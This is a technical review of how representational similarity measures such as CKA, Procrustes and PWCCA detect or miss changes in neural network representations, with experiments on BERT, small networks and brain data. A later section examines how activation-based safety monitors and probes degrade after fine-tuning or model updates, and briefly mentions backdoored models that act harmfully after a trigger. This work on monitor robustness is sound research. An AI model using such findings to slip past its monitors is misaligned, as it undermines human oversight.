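In 2021, Ding and colleagues proposed a way to collect such evidence. They treat a dissimilarity measure as a statistical test of whether two representations are essentially the same or importantly different. They judge it by its sensitivity to changes that affect what a representation can do and its specificity against changes that do not.

To apply the two ideas, they use a score, f, for what a representation can do, such as the accuracy of a linear probe on some task. They take the representation with the highest f in a set as the reference, A. For every other representation B, they compute the distance d(A, B) and the loss of function |f(A) − f(B)|. They then compute the rank correlation between the distances and the losses. A rank correlation of 1 means that the distance measure puts the representations in the same order as their loss of function.

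Two poor representations can have the same accuracy but make different mistakes, so a measure that correctly placed them far apart would get a lower score. Using the best representation as the reference avoids this problem.

Ding and colleagues expect correlations well below 1, because a good measure must respond to every important difference and f measures only one. Their method also counts differences between random seeds as important when they change f, whereas the 2019 layer-matching test treats all such differences as unimportant.

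### Deleting components from BERT

For their deletion test, Ding and colleagues removed the principal components of one 768-neuron layer of BERT base in order, starting with the smallest. At each stage they measured the distance between the truncated layer and the intact one. They also trained a linear probe on the truncated layer to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, a standard task called SST-2. With the last layer intact, the probe's accuracy was 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

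Each measure has its own scale, so it needs its own baseline for judging whether a distance is large. The team used the average distance between BERT models trained from different random seeds, and called a deletion detectable once it produced a larger distance than that. The results for the last layer are below, with computed values in the third and fifth columns.

| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Components left | Probe accuracy at that point | Share of the advantage over guessing lost |
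|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 346 | 75% | 17% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 115 | 70% | 33% |
| CKA | 97% | 23 | 63% | 57% |

Even after a layer has lost more than half of its advantage over guessing, its CKA similarity to the original is still about the same as that of the same layer in another BERT. Ding and colleagues summarize this by saying that CKA fails to detect changes outside the top ten principal components, though 3% of 768 components is about 23, not ten.

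The same figures show roughly where the information about sentiment lies. Deleting the smallest 422 components lowers accuracy by five points, deleting the next 231 lowers it by another five, and deleting the next 92 lowers it by seven. The remaining 23 keep the probe 13 points above chance. The average contributions per component in these four groups are about 0.01, 0.02, 0.08 and 0.6 points (computed). Large components contribute much more than small ones, as a defender of CKA would expect, but there are so many small ones that the 745 deleted components account for 17 of the probe's 30 points above chance. Accuracies don't strictly add up, and deleting the components in another order would divide the points differently.

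The detection threshold depends on both how strongly a measure responds to deletion and how large its distances between seeds are, so a measure could detect deletion early just because its seed distances are small. That doesn't explain PWCCA's early detection, because its seed distances are very large. PWCCA can respond to deletion only because it averages over all 768 dimensions of the intact layer and counts each deleted dimension as a correlation of zero. If it averaged over only the remaining dimensions, the result would stay at 1.

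### From one threshold to 140 representations

Ding and colleagues then turned the deletion test into a benchmark that needs no threshold. They took ten BERT models trained with different seeds and deleted components from each model's representations at 14 levels, from none to all but one. This gave 140 representations for each of the last five layers. They left out earlier layers, where the probe does little better than chance. The table shows the rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) between distance and loss of accuracy on SST-2.

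| Layer | CKA | CCA (plain mean) | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.668 | 0.700 | 0.764 | 0.776 |
| 9 | 0.706 | 0.728 | 0.813 | 0.825 |
| 10 | 0.818 | 0.748 | 0.873 | 0.874 |
| 11 | 0.797 | 0.781 | 0.918 | 0.922 |
| 12 | 0.766 | 0.810 | 0.932 | 0.955 |
| Average | 0.751 | 0.753 | 0.860 | 0.870 |

CKA does worse than Procrustes and PWCCA in every layer. Plain CCA, which weights all components equally, does about as badly as CKA, which weights them by squared variance. The two best measures use weightings between these extremes, so the benchmark is evidence against CKA's particular weighting, not against weighting by variance in general.

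Within a single network, deleting more components increases the distance by any of these measures and tends to lower accuracy, so even a measure that barely responds to deletion gets that order right. This may help explain CKA's correlation of 0.751. Comparing different networks is harder, and 126 of the 140 representations come from a different seed than the reference. By CKA, the intact last layer of another BERT is typically further from the reference than the reference's own last layer with 700 components deleted, although the intact layer does much better on the task.

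The benchmark has two limitations. It mostly tests severe damage, since seven of its 14 levels delete at least 650 components. Ding and colleagues also report no confidence intervals for these correlations, because representations that share a seed are not independent.

### The case for ignoring the tail

The best argument for CKA's emphasis on high-variance components is that the low-variance ones change from one training run to the next. Kornblith and colleagues plotted the CIFAR-10 test images on the two largest principal components of a layer and coloured each image by its position. They then plotted the same images, with the same colours, on the two largest components of a network trained from another seed. The arrangement of colours was nearly the same in both plots.

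The shared subspace described in the previous section, which has only about ten dimensions in the layer before the output, is evidence for the same conclusion. The large components match across seeds, but most small ones do not.

Networks trained from different seeds classify images about equally well. According to the defence of CKA, this shared ability therefore can't depend on components that differ between the networks, and the rest of the low-variance tail is mostly noise from random initialisation. A measure that gave it full weight would mainly reflect differences in seed.

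Recordings from monkeys give this view some support. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a decoder on neural activity from the prefrontal cortex. Its accuracy rose slightly when they dropped the components with the lowest variance, so at least those components hurt the decoder more than they helped it.

Removing the smaller components from BERT's representations lowered the probe's accuracy, so the defence can't hold everywhere. The evidence from CIFAR-10 is also less general than it looks. Separating ten classes takes at most nine dimensions after centring, so training on that task creates little need for a larger shared subspace, whereas a language model has to draw far more distinctions.

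Two networks can hold the same information even when their individual principal components don't match. Suppose both networks encode a feature weakly. The feature will rarely be a principal component by itself, because PCA mixes it with other directions of similar variance, many of which depend on the random seed. The low-variance components of the two networks then don't match one to one, even though a linear probe could recover the feature from either network.

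Ding and colleagues found that distances between BERT models fine-tuned with different seeds partly track differences in how well the models handle sentences unlike their training data.

### Useful features with little variance

The defence assumes that networks represent their important features with high variance. Researchers can check this in experiments where they know exactly what a network computes. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to compute two unrelated properties of a list of 32 binary inputs, with a separate output for each. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks computed both perfectly on new examples.

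The two features play the same role in the layer before the output, where a single linear step extracts each of them, but they differ greatly in variance. A follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that in one such network the easy feature accounts for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for around 5%.

We can estimate the effect on CKA by putting these shares into the replacement formula from the previous section, assuming that each feature lies along one principal component. If something unrelated replaced the hard feature, the network would lose one of the two things it was trained to do, but CKA would still be 0.99 or more, however the rest of the variance is distributed. The Procrustes cosine could fall to 0.95 (both values are computed).

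A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Lampinen and colleagues also intervened on the layer by adding or subtracting the average difference in activations between inputs with and without a feature. Doing this for the hard feature flipped the network's answers about that feature on every test item, so the network does use the low-variance direction to produce its output. The intervention changed answers about the easy feature only when it was extremely large. Flipping answers about the hard feature also took a smaller intervention than flipping answers about the easy one.

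With only the top two principal components, the network's accuracy on the easy feature was still perfect, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until the team kept at least four. When they trained networks on more easy features, the hard one moved further down the spectrum. The finding is therefore more about features just below the largest components than about the hundreds of tiny components in a layer of BERT.

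A feature could take up less variance because it was difficult, because the network learned it later, or because it was rare in the training data. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap between hard and easy features but did not close it. In small Transformers trained on English sentences generated from a grammar, features with many possible values, such as which noun was the subject, dominated the layer before the output. Whether that noun was singular or plural took up much less variance.

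The pattern has exceptions. In ResNets, a family of image models, the shape of a single object took up more variance than its colour, although the models learned colour sooner. In small networks fully trained with moderate dropout (switching off random neurons during training) and the Adam optimiser, the hard feature took up slightly more variance than the easy one. Variance is therefore an unreliable guide to importance, and the size and direction of the error depend on the architecture and the training.

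Variance still helps to predict what a new learner will pick up from a representation, though it is a weaker guide to what the existing network already uses. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on these representations, with a label that both features predicted equally well. The classifiers favoured the easy feature, and this preference was stronger when both features predicted the label better. The result fits Kornblith and colleagues' argument that gradient descent makes progress first along high-variance directions.

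Lampinen and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Friedman and colleagues on Transformers trained on bracket sequences. Keeping only the top principal components of the vectors that guide attention preserved accuracy on familiar data, but the simplified model failed on harder test sets. So components that look dispensable on one set of inputs can matter on another. This result and the BERT test support the critics of CKA, but they come from small Transformers trained on artificial text and an early language model, so they don't show how much information the low-variance directions of today's far larger language models contain.

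### Can two networks differ without either being noisy?

The follow-up by Lampinen and colleagues is relevant to the claim that whatever fails to match between seeds is noise. It compares networks using representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience that correlates the distances between inputs in one system with those in another. Like CKA, RSA responds mostly to the directions with the most variance.

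Networks trained on several hard features looked less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy features of the same inputs, even though only the networks trained on hard features can solve the hard tasks. A researcher who treated the similarity between the hard-feature networks as the highest any network could reach, and the remaining difference as noise, would rank the wrong networks as the best match.

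This happens partly because networks can compute a non-linear feature in more than one way. The simplest case is "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. One network can use a neuron for "at least one input is on" and a neuron for "both are on", and subtract the second from the first. Another can use neurons for "only the first is on" and "only the second is on", and add them.

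| Inputs | At least one | Both | Only the first | Only the second | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither network contains any noise, both give the same answer to every input, and a linear readout recovers that answer exactly from either network's pair of neurons. But their linear CKA is only 0.20 (computed). In both networks, XOR is the smaller of the two principal components, with half the variance of the larger. The larger component counts how many inputs are on in one network, while in the other it records which input is on, and these two patterns are uncorrelated. The networks therefore differ in their high-variance component and match in the low-variance one, which carries the useful feature.

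People's brains may differ in a similar way. Lampinen and colleagues cite brain recordings of people understanding language, in which different people shared a few dimensions, but those dimensions left out most of the explainable variance within each person. Random measurement error can't account for explainable variance, so the part that people don't share is not simply noise.

### A high score without the task variable

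These experiments show that a trained network can keep information it needs in a direction with little variance. Cloos and colleagues asked how high a similarity score can go while such information is missing. They used neural recordings from five experiments on monkeys. In two of the experiments, the monkeys watched coloured moving dots and had to judge either the colour or the motion, depending on the context. It should be possible to decode from the recordings which context applied.

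They began with a table of random numbers the same size as the recordings and adjusted it step by step to maximise its similarity score with the recordings, stopping when the score was close to 1. Along the way, they trained linear classifiers to read the context from the table.

For recordings from the frontal eye field, a region that helps control eye movements, CKA came close to its maximum while the classifiers still read the context less accurately from the artificial data than from the real recordings. Unregularised linear regression had the same problem. Cloos and colleagues counted the artificial data as adequate once the classifiers' accuracy was 90% of the way from chance to their accuracy on the real data. The score at which this happened differed so widely between measures and data sets that no single cut-off marks a "good" score. In the prefrontal recordings, it was below 0.5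 for some measures and near 1 for others. For a version of Procrustes that converts its cosine into an angle and rescales it to run from 0 to 1, it was about 0.5 in the prefrontal recordings but about 0.8 in the frontal eye field.

To find the reason, the team tracked how well the artificial data captured each principal component of the real data as the score rose. Under CKA, the data captured the largest component first and the smaller ones only at very high scores, whereas under the angular Procrustes score it captured smaller components much earlier. In a two-dimensional example, the measures behaved alike when both components had similar variance and diverged as the second component's variance shrank. Converting CKA to an angle made it more sensitive to weak components, but in that example the data still captured the second component only at a high score, so CKA and Procrustes differ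 in more than the scale of their scores.

They also replaced single components of the real recordings with random noise of the same variance. In all five data sets, CKA weighted each component by its squared variance and the Procrustes cosine weighted it by its variance, as derived in the previous section. Replacing one of ten equal-variance components leaves both scores at about 0.90. If the replaced component still has a tenth of the variance but another component has half, the Procrustes cosine is still 0.90 but CKA is at least 0.96 (computed). A component's weight in CKA therefore depends on how the rest of the variance is distributed. Random data with the same spectrum as the recordings also reproduced the order in which the components appeared, so this behaviour comes from the spectrum and does not require brain data.

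Cloos and colleagues optimised their data directly for a high similarity score, without training a network on a task. Their experiment proves that CKA can be near 1 even when a task variable is poorly encoded, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. They also point out that the order in which components appear depends on the optimisation method as well as the measure. The possibility that CKA overlooks something important is more than theoretical, because the networks that Lampinen and colleagues trained rely on features to which CKA gives little weight.

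### An average over tasks does not protect any one task

A more principled defence of CKA connects the score to what a linear readout can extract. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, proved that linear CKA is a normalised average, over many tasks, of how well the best readouts of two representations agree.

A task here is a target z, a list with one number for each of the n inputs. A readout is a weighted sum of the neurons, Xw. Harvey and colleagues choose the weights to make the readout follow the target while keeping the weights small, by maximising

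(1/n) zᵀXw − (b/2)‖w‖²

where b > 0 sets the cost of large weights. Setting the gradient to zero gives w = Xᵀz/(nb), so the readout is XXᵀz/(nb), the Gram matrix applied to the target. For the second network it is YYᵀz/(nb). The agreement between the two readouts is their inner product, which is proportional to zᵀXXᵀYYᵀz.

The average agreement over random targets with uncorrelated, unit-variance entries is proportional to the trace of XXᵀYYᵀ, which is the numerator of CKA. Dividing this average by the square root of the product of each network's average agreement with itself gives CKA exactly.

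This makes CKA more than an arbitrary comparison of shapes, but the example with four photographs shows that we can learn little about one task from the average. In that example, the first network encodes 2u and v, and the second encodes 2u and w. If we use each pattern as a target of length 1, the Gram matrices multiply it by the following amounts.

| Target | First network | Second network | Agreement between readouts |
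|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or vehicle (u) | 16 | 16 | 256 |
| Day or night (v) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Landscape or portrait (w) | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The total agreement is 256, and each network's agreement with itself is 16² + 4² = 272, so CKA is 256/272 ≈ 0.94, as found earlier. The networks agree completely on one task and not at all on the other two, so if every task counted equally, the average match would be 1/3. CKA is much higher because it averages the agreements before normalising. Targets with strong readouts therefore dominate both averages, and the 0.94 gives no information about the lighting.

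Weak features get weak readouts because reading a weak feature at full strength takes large weights, which the penalty on weights discourages. This penalty is a reasonable model of a brain area or a later layer that can't use large weights or has to cope with noise, but a poor model of the networks of Lampinen and colleagues, whose output layers read the low-variance feature without error. If the penalty falls on the size of the readout's output, (1/n)‖Xw‖², instead of on the weights, the same derivation leads to CCA, in which a weak feature counts as much as a strong one.

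The random targets are unrealistic as well, because they give every input an arbitrary label. Real tasks usually give similar labels to similar inputs, so many of them probably depend on the large components more than random targets do. This is a reason to trust CKA on the broad distinctions a network was trained to make, but not on subtle ones such as the hard feature in the small networks above.

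Harvey and colleagues also considered the best and worst cases, which are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of ½(K_X K_Y + K_Y K_X), where K_X and K_Y are the scaled Gram matrices. Unless the targets are restricted, the worst case does not provide the safeguard that the average lacks, because a target that is the same for every input has zero agreement in any centred representation. The minimum is therefore never above 0, even for two identical networks. A researcher with a particular task in mind can get a useful answer from the same framework by replacing the random targets with the target for that task.

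*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) partly supports the defence. It reports that CKA correlates strongly with measures of usable information, the information that a given family of predictors can extract. It also concludes that representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity; the XOR networks, for example, compute the same function but have a low CKA. The sufficiency claim is safest when the match is complete. If CKA is exactly 1, any linear readout of one representation has a counterpart in the other. A CKA of 0.94 doesn't guarantee this for a particular pair of representations and a particular task, even if CKA and usable information correlate strongly across many pairs.

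## When does invariance to rotation hide a real change?

Because QQᵀ = I for any orthogonal matrix Q, the Gram matrix (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ equals XXᵀ, and CKA(X, XQ) is exactly 1. Conversely, if CKA is exactly 1, the two Gram matrices are proportional, so the representations differ only by a rotation or reflection and a uniform scaling (after adding zero columns if one has fewer neurons). A researcher can therefore infer from a score of 1 that such a transformation exists, but not which one it is. Whether the difference matters depends on what uses the representation afterwards.

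### Turning one class instead of everything

The proof requires the same Q for every input. If training rotates the representations of only some inputs, the Gram matrix changes. In the example with four photographs, the first network places the two animals at (2, 1) and (2, −1) and the two vehicles at (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). Suppose training rotates the vehicles by 90° about the origin but leaves the animals in place. The distance within each pair stays the same, but the distance between the daylight animal and the night vehicle shrinks from 4.5 to 3.2, and CKA falls to 0.81 (computed).

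CKA can detect a change in how inputs are grouped if the change involves enough variance. Rotating the whole representation preserves this grouping and changes only which neurons carry which information.

### Rotations that later weights undo

A rotation often makes no difference to the network, because the next layer's weights W can undo it. If training turns the activations h into hQ and W into QᵀW, the product hW stays the same, and so does every output. In *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, Han (2026) rotated the activations in layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, by increasing amounts. The squared difference between the original and rotated activations grew to about 700,000, while CKA stayed at 1 to machine precision. CKA was the more useful measure here, because adjusting the next layer's weights could undo each of these rotations.

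In a Transformer, every set of weights that reads from or writes to the rotated activations has to compensate for the rotation. The usual kind of normalisation divides the activations by their root mean square, then multiplies each neuron by its own learned gain. A rotation preserves the root mean square but generally changes the effect of the gains, so Han treats the compensation as exact only for rotations compatible with the gains. An engineer can remove this restriction by merging the gains into the next weight matrix, which leaves the outputs unchanged. The merged weights can then undo any rotation.

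A rotation changes the outputs if the later weights stay the same. Another of Han's experiments shows that a high CKA guarantees little about those weights. Han damaged language models and then restored their internal representations until CKA with the original was about 0.99 in each layer. The restored models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was still 100 to 10,000 times the original's, and their top prediction almost never matched the original's. Training on the original model's outputs instead brought perplexity to within about 1% of the original's and agreement on the top prediction to 98%, although the representations were no better aligned.

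Rotation is only one possible explanation for the failure of the restored models. The earlier calculations showed that CKA can also be 0.99 when many small principal components have been lost, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

### A readout left behind

The four photographs show what happens when a rotation preserves all the information but the readout is not adjusted for it. A readout trained on the original positions classifies a photograph as an animal if its first coordinate is positive. A 90° rotation then moves each point from (x, y) to (−y, x).

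| Photograph | Before | After | Correct label | Old readout's label after the turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | animal | vehicle |
| 2 | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | animal | animal |
| 3 | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) | vehicle | vehicle |
| 4 | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) | vehicle | animal |

The old readout's accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. A retrained readout uses the second coordinate and gets all four right. CKA between the two versions is 1.

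Smaller rotations can be harmless. After a rotation by θ, the old readout's score for an animal is 2cos θ plus or minus sin θ. Both animals' scores stay positive, and accuracy stays at 100%, until tan θ reaches 2 at about 63°. Between 63° and 117° accuracy is 50%, and above 117° the readout gets every photograph wrong.

A fixed threshold can fail at a much smaller rotation. Suppose a user flags only photographs that score at least 1.5. Both animals originally score 2, so the user flags both. After a 35° rotation they score 2.2 and 1.1, so the user flags only one of them, although both animals still score higher than both vehicles.

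Other stored vectors go out of date in the same way. A steering vector is a fixed vector that a researcher adds to a network's activations to change its behaviour. In the original coordinates, adding (4, 0) to the daylight vehicle at (−2, 1) gives the position of the daylight animal. After the 90° turn, adding the same vector pushes a photograph towards "night" without changing its subject. Search systems have the same problem with embeddings, the activation vectors they store for each document or image. If a system embeds new queries with a rotated network and compares them with embeddings from the old one, it fails to match them correctly. In this example, each photograph's new position is perpendicular to its old one.

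### When the axes themselves matter

Rotation also matters when a later step treats each neuron separately. Most networks apply a non-linear function to one neuron at a time, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The ReLU moves the original four points to (2, 1), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), which are still distinct. If we first rotate the points by 45°, both coordinates of both vehicles become negative, so the ReLU moves both vehicles to (0, 0). No later layer can then distinguish the daylight vehicle from the night one.

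The computed CKA between the original and rotated versions is 1 before the ReLU and 0.92 after it. A researcher would miss the change by comparing only the activations before the ReLU, but could find it by also comparing those after.

Pruning a network, which means removing individual neurons, also depends on the axes. Removing the second neuron from the original representation deletes the information about lighting and leaves the subject intact. After a 45° rotation, each neuron encodes a mixture of lighting and subject, so removing either neuron damages the information about both. Rotation also matters to researchers who study which inputs make a single neuron respond, because their findings apply to one set of axes.

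A privileged basis is a coordinate system whose individual axes matter to how a network computes or to how people analyse it. If a network's axes were arbitrary, its neurons would match those of a separately trained network, or of a brain, no better than randomly chosen directions do. Khosla and colleagues examined this in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024). According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), they found that brains and artificial networks can agree in their native axes as well as in the information they carry. Single neurons in a model can respond to inputs in ways systematically similar to those of single neurons or small volumes of tissue in a brain.

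That finding weakens the case for treating rotations as irrelevant by default. But it comes from comparing different systems, so it doesn't show how often training rotates one network's representation. *Contravariance Theory* goes further and argues that the constraints of a task produce the privileged axes. It argues that on hard enough tasks, networks that match in performance also end up matching neuron by neuron, so the choice of similarity measure hardly matters. This is a theoretical argument about minimal solutions to hard tasks, and a particular pair of trained networks may not meet its conditions.

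### Do probes survive fine-tuning?

Stored readouts are common in AI safety. Developers train linear probes on a language model's activations to flag harmful requests or private data, then update the model and may keep the old probe. Several studies from 2026 tested how well old probes work after such updates. Most of them measure a probe by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

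In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes for four safety tasks on two language models and applied them unchanged to updated versions of the models. Quantisation, which stores weights in fewer bits, did little harm, with a median fall in AUC of at most 0.006. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, lowered the median by 0.037, and in 43% of cases the AUC fell by 0.05 or more.

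In 42 cases Duan also retrained the probe on the updated model. The median retrained probe recovered 98% of the lost AUC, so the information had mostly survived but the old probe no longer decoded it correctly. Duan also fitted a map from the updated model's activations back to the original model's, using pairs of old and new activations but no labels. With this map, the old probe regained at least half of its lost AUC or rose above 0.70 in all 111 cases that needed repair. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs made the probes worse.

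These results have the same pattern as those for the photographs, and Duan attributes the failures to rotated coordinates. But Duan did not identify which directions had moved, so stretching or another linear change could also have contributed. The damage also varied by task, with AUC falling by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes that detect private data, compared with 8% for probes that predict refusals. Duan suggests that private details may occupy low-variance directions, which fine-tuning displaces more easily. If so, both of CKA's limits would apply to the change.

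A probe can still work after a measured rotation. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on another model's written reasoning. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17° to 35° between the base models and their successors, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

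The geometry of the photographs suggests why, since a turn of 35° is well short of the 63° at which that readout fails. Tsatsos also calculated the effect that rotation alone should have. If the two classes are equal round clouds and the safety direction turns by θ, the old probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the distance between them. For the reasoning models this predicts 82% to 86%, but the probes kept 88% to 98%. Part of the rotation was probably in directions perpendicular to the probe's weights, which doesn't affect the score.

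The old thresholds did worse. At its default threshold, the original probe flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. On the reasoning models, the same probes and threshold flagged 38% to 68% of such prompts.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later release. From Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, the lowest CKA in any layer was 0.993 and the probe's AUC barely changed (0.9163 before, 0.9161 after), but its false-alarm rate roughly tripled. For one update of Mistral-7B, the lowest CKA was 0.918 and the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

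CKA would have given a user of that Llama probe no warning, but rotation has not been established as the cause. Shire and Kim could explain the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 comparisons, using only the mean and spread of the probe's scores on harmless prompts. CKA ignores a shift in the mean and a uniform change of scale. Fitting the best rotation from the new activations to the old ones didn't reliably repair the thresholds. The false-alarm rate was still more than a factor of 1.5 from its target in six of the nine comparisons in the study's first phase.

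The results also depend on which token positions the activations come from. *Represented but misread* (2026) moved probes for a text's authorship between base models and their fully trained versions. At the positions of the text itself, the moved probes did only slightly worse. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, even probes trained and tested on the fully trained version did worse than probes trained and tested on the base model, in four of six model families on at least one set of texts. A rotation can't explain that loss, because a linear probe trained on the rotated activations would compensate for the rotation.

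Researchers have run similar tests with feature dictionaries, which describe activations as combinations of a few interpretable directions. Tsatsos recounts that Kissane and colleagues (2024) applied a dictionary trained on the base version of Mistral-7B to its chat version. The dictionary preserved 98.85% of the chat model's predictive performance, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat model. But on Gemma v1 2B, the base dictionary reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly. Galichin and colleagues (2026) later found that base dictionaries reconstructed chat activations 7% to 8% worse across three model families. The features stayed relevant in the chat models but activated in different patterns.

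Fine-tuned models inherit their coordinates from the base model, which probably explains why so much carries over. Separately trained models don't share a starting point. Tsatsos cites a 2024 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who built models that behave harmfully after a trigger. A direction for detecting the trigger worked across models with the same base but not across different bases. A high CKA between two separately trained models therefore gives little reason to expect a probe trained on one to work on the other without realignment.

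Another option is to use probe inputs that a rotation can't change. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes probes that use the angles between a prompt's activations and those of a fixed set of reference prompts. Rotating the whole representation preserves these angles, as long as the user recomputes the reference activations with the updated model.

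### A statistic that changes when CKA cannot

Raju's single-author preprint is the most direct study of what CKA misses under rotation. It introduces feature-split stability, also called Shesha, a statistic computed from one representation. Raju randomly splits the coordinates into two halves and, within each half, calculates the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine of the angle) between every pair of inputs. He then takes the rank correlation between the two lists of distances and averages it over many random splits, usually 30.

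A value near 1 means any half of the coordinates gives nearly the same arrangement of inputs as the other half. A value near 0 means the two halves rank the distances in unrelated ways, and a negative value means they tend to rank them in opposite orders.

Raju's smallest counterexample uses the same patterns as the photographs, with each neuron duplicated, so that X = [2u, v, 2u, v]. There are three ways to divide four neurons into two pairs:

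- neurons 1 and 2 against 3 and 4, where both halves contain 2u and v, so the correlation is 1
- neurons 1 and 4 against 2 and 3, where the same is true
- neurons 1 and 3 against 2 and 4, where one half contains only the subject of the photograph and the other only the lighting, so the correlation is −1/2.

The average is 1/2. Rotating neurons 1 and 3 into each other by about 53° turns the two copies of 2u into −0.4u and 2.8u. Each of the first two splits now has one half in which lighting dominates and one in which the subject dominates, so its correlation falls from 1 to 1/2. The third split is unaffected, and the average falls to 1/6. CKA between the original and rotated versions is exactly 1.

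Raju found a larger difference in a larger example, which used 200 inputs generated from five hidden variables and mixed at random into 64 coordinates with a little noise. Every coordinate contained some of each variable, so any 32 coordinates carried similar information, and stability was 0.903. Rotating the data onto its principal components concentrated the five variables in a few coordinates, so a random half of the coordinates contained some of the variables but not others. Stability fell to −0.008, while CKA stayed at 1.000.

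Raju also expressed the activations of trained models in principal-component coordinates. These tests combine a rotation with the deletion of the smaller components.

| Representation | Change | CKA with the original | Stability before | Stability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four inputs, four neurons | two neurons rotated | 1 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| 200 inputs, 64 coordinates | rotated onto principal components | 1.000 | 0.903 | −0.008 |
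| Vision models | top 300 principal components kept | 0.972 | 0.732 | −0.136 |
| Language models | top 300 principal components kept | 0.993 | 0.761 | −0.098 |

The low stability in the last two rows probably comes from the change of axes, because principal components have very different variances and each one carries information the others lack. Lost information can't explain it, because stability fell as Raju kept more components, even though CKA rose. This happened in all seven domains he tested, including audio, proteins and recordings from neurons.

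CKA can also fall sharply while stability barely changes. Deleting the largest principal component of a synthetic representation lowered CKA to 0.27 but stability only from 0.981 to 0.955. Every coordinate in that representation was a mixture of many components, so what remained was still similar in the two halves. Under other changes, such as adding noise or selecting features at random, CKA and stability tended to rise and fall together, with a rank correlation of 0.75.

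### Does low stability mean that a network has reorganised?

The counterexamples prove that CKA can stay at 1 while the distribution of information over the coordinates changes, but they don't show that training produces such changes. In both exact cases, Raju chose the rotation and applied it to synthetic data. In the tests with trained models, he changed the coordinates after training, so the low stability comes from the new coordinates rather than a change in the network.

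Raju's controlled training experiment comes closer to a real reorganisation. He trained an image model, ResNet-18, with 15 random seeds each on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. He varied the strength of sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method for finding weights whose error stays low when they change slightly, and compared the resulting models with ones trained ordinarily, at a strength of zero.

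| SAM strength | CKA, CIFAR-10 | Stability, CIFAR-10 | CKA, CIFAR-100 | Stability, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.806 | 1.000 | 0.805 |
| 0.01 | 0.949 | 0.831 | 0.772 | 0.805 |
| 0.05 | 0.938 | 0.872 | 0.777 | 0.806 |
| 0.20 | 0.925 | 0.851 | 0.765 | 0.822 |

Accuracy changed by about one percentage point or less on each data set. Stability rose while CKA fell, so the two statistics measure different things in trained networks. But a pure rotation would not have changed CKA. On CIFAR-100, CKA changed more than stability, dropping to 0.772 at the weakest setting while stability stayed the same. Some of that drop may be ordinary variation between training runs, because the 1.000 in the first row compares a model with itself.

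Low stability isn't necessarily a defect. Among 36 families of vision models, DINOv2 had the lowest stability on CIFAR-10 (0.368) and was in the bottom quarter on five of six data sets. But it was also one of the best families at transferring to new tasks, ranking second on CIFAR-10 and first on Flowers-102, a collection of flower photographs. Raju estimated transfer with LogME, a score that predicts how well a linear classifier will do. DINOv2's successor, DINOv3, had a higher average stability (0.722 against 0.485) but a lower average transfer score. The two generations differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

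To test whether low stability causes problems when only part of a representation is used, Raju trained linear probes on 100 random halves of each model's coordinates and measured how much their accuracy varied. Across all 170 models, more stable representations had more consistent probes on five of the six data sets, after Raju adjusted for LogME. But LogME predicted consistency more reliably, and on Flowers-102, DINOv2 had the lowest stability of all the families and also the most consistent probes. Stability is therefore at most a supplementary warning sign for practitioners who train probes on subsets of neurons.

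Stability is also a poor detector of rotation, because it shows whether information is spread redundantly over the coordinates, not whether the coordinates are still the same ones. The 90° turn that made the old readout useless swapped the two neurons and reversed the sign of one. Stability doesn't depend on the order or signs of the neurons, so it is −1/2 both before and after the turn (computed). Another random rotation of the 64-coordinate example would also leave stability close to 0.9, because randomly mixed coordinates would stay randomly mixed, but a stored probe would fail.

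The most fundamental objection is that the coordinate system may be arbitrary. If later weights can undo any rotation, a statistic that depends on the axes may describe an accident of training. Raju accepts this concern but replies that stability measures something different from CKA: how well parts of one representation agree with each other. He considers it useful when the native coordinates are part of the analysis, as with pruning, dropout and probes restricted to some of the neurons. He writes that sensitivity to rotation is no advantage when only rotation-invariant properties matter. He did not test steering or other interventions on activations.

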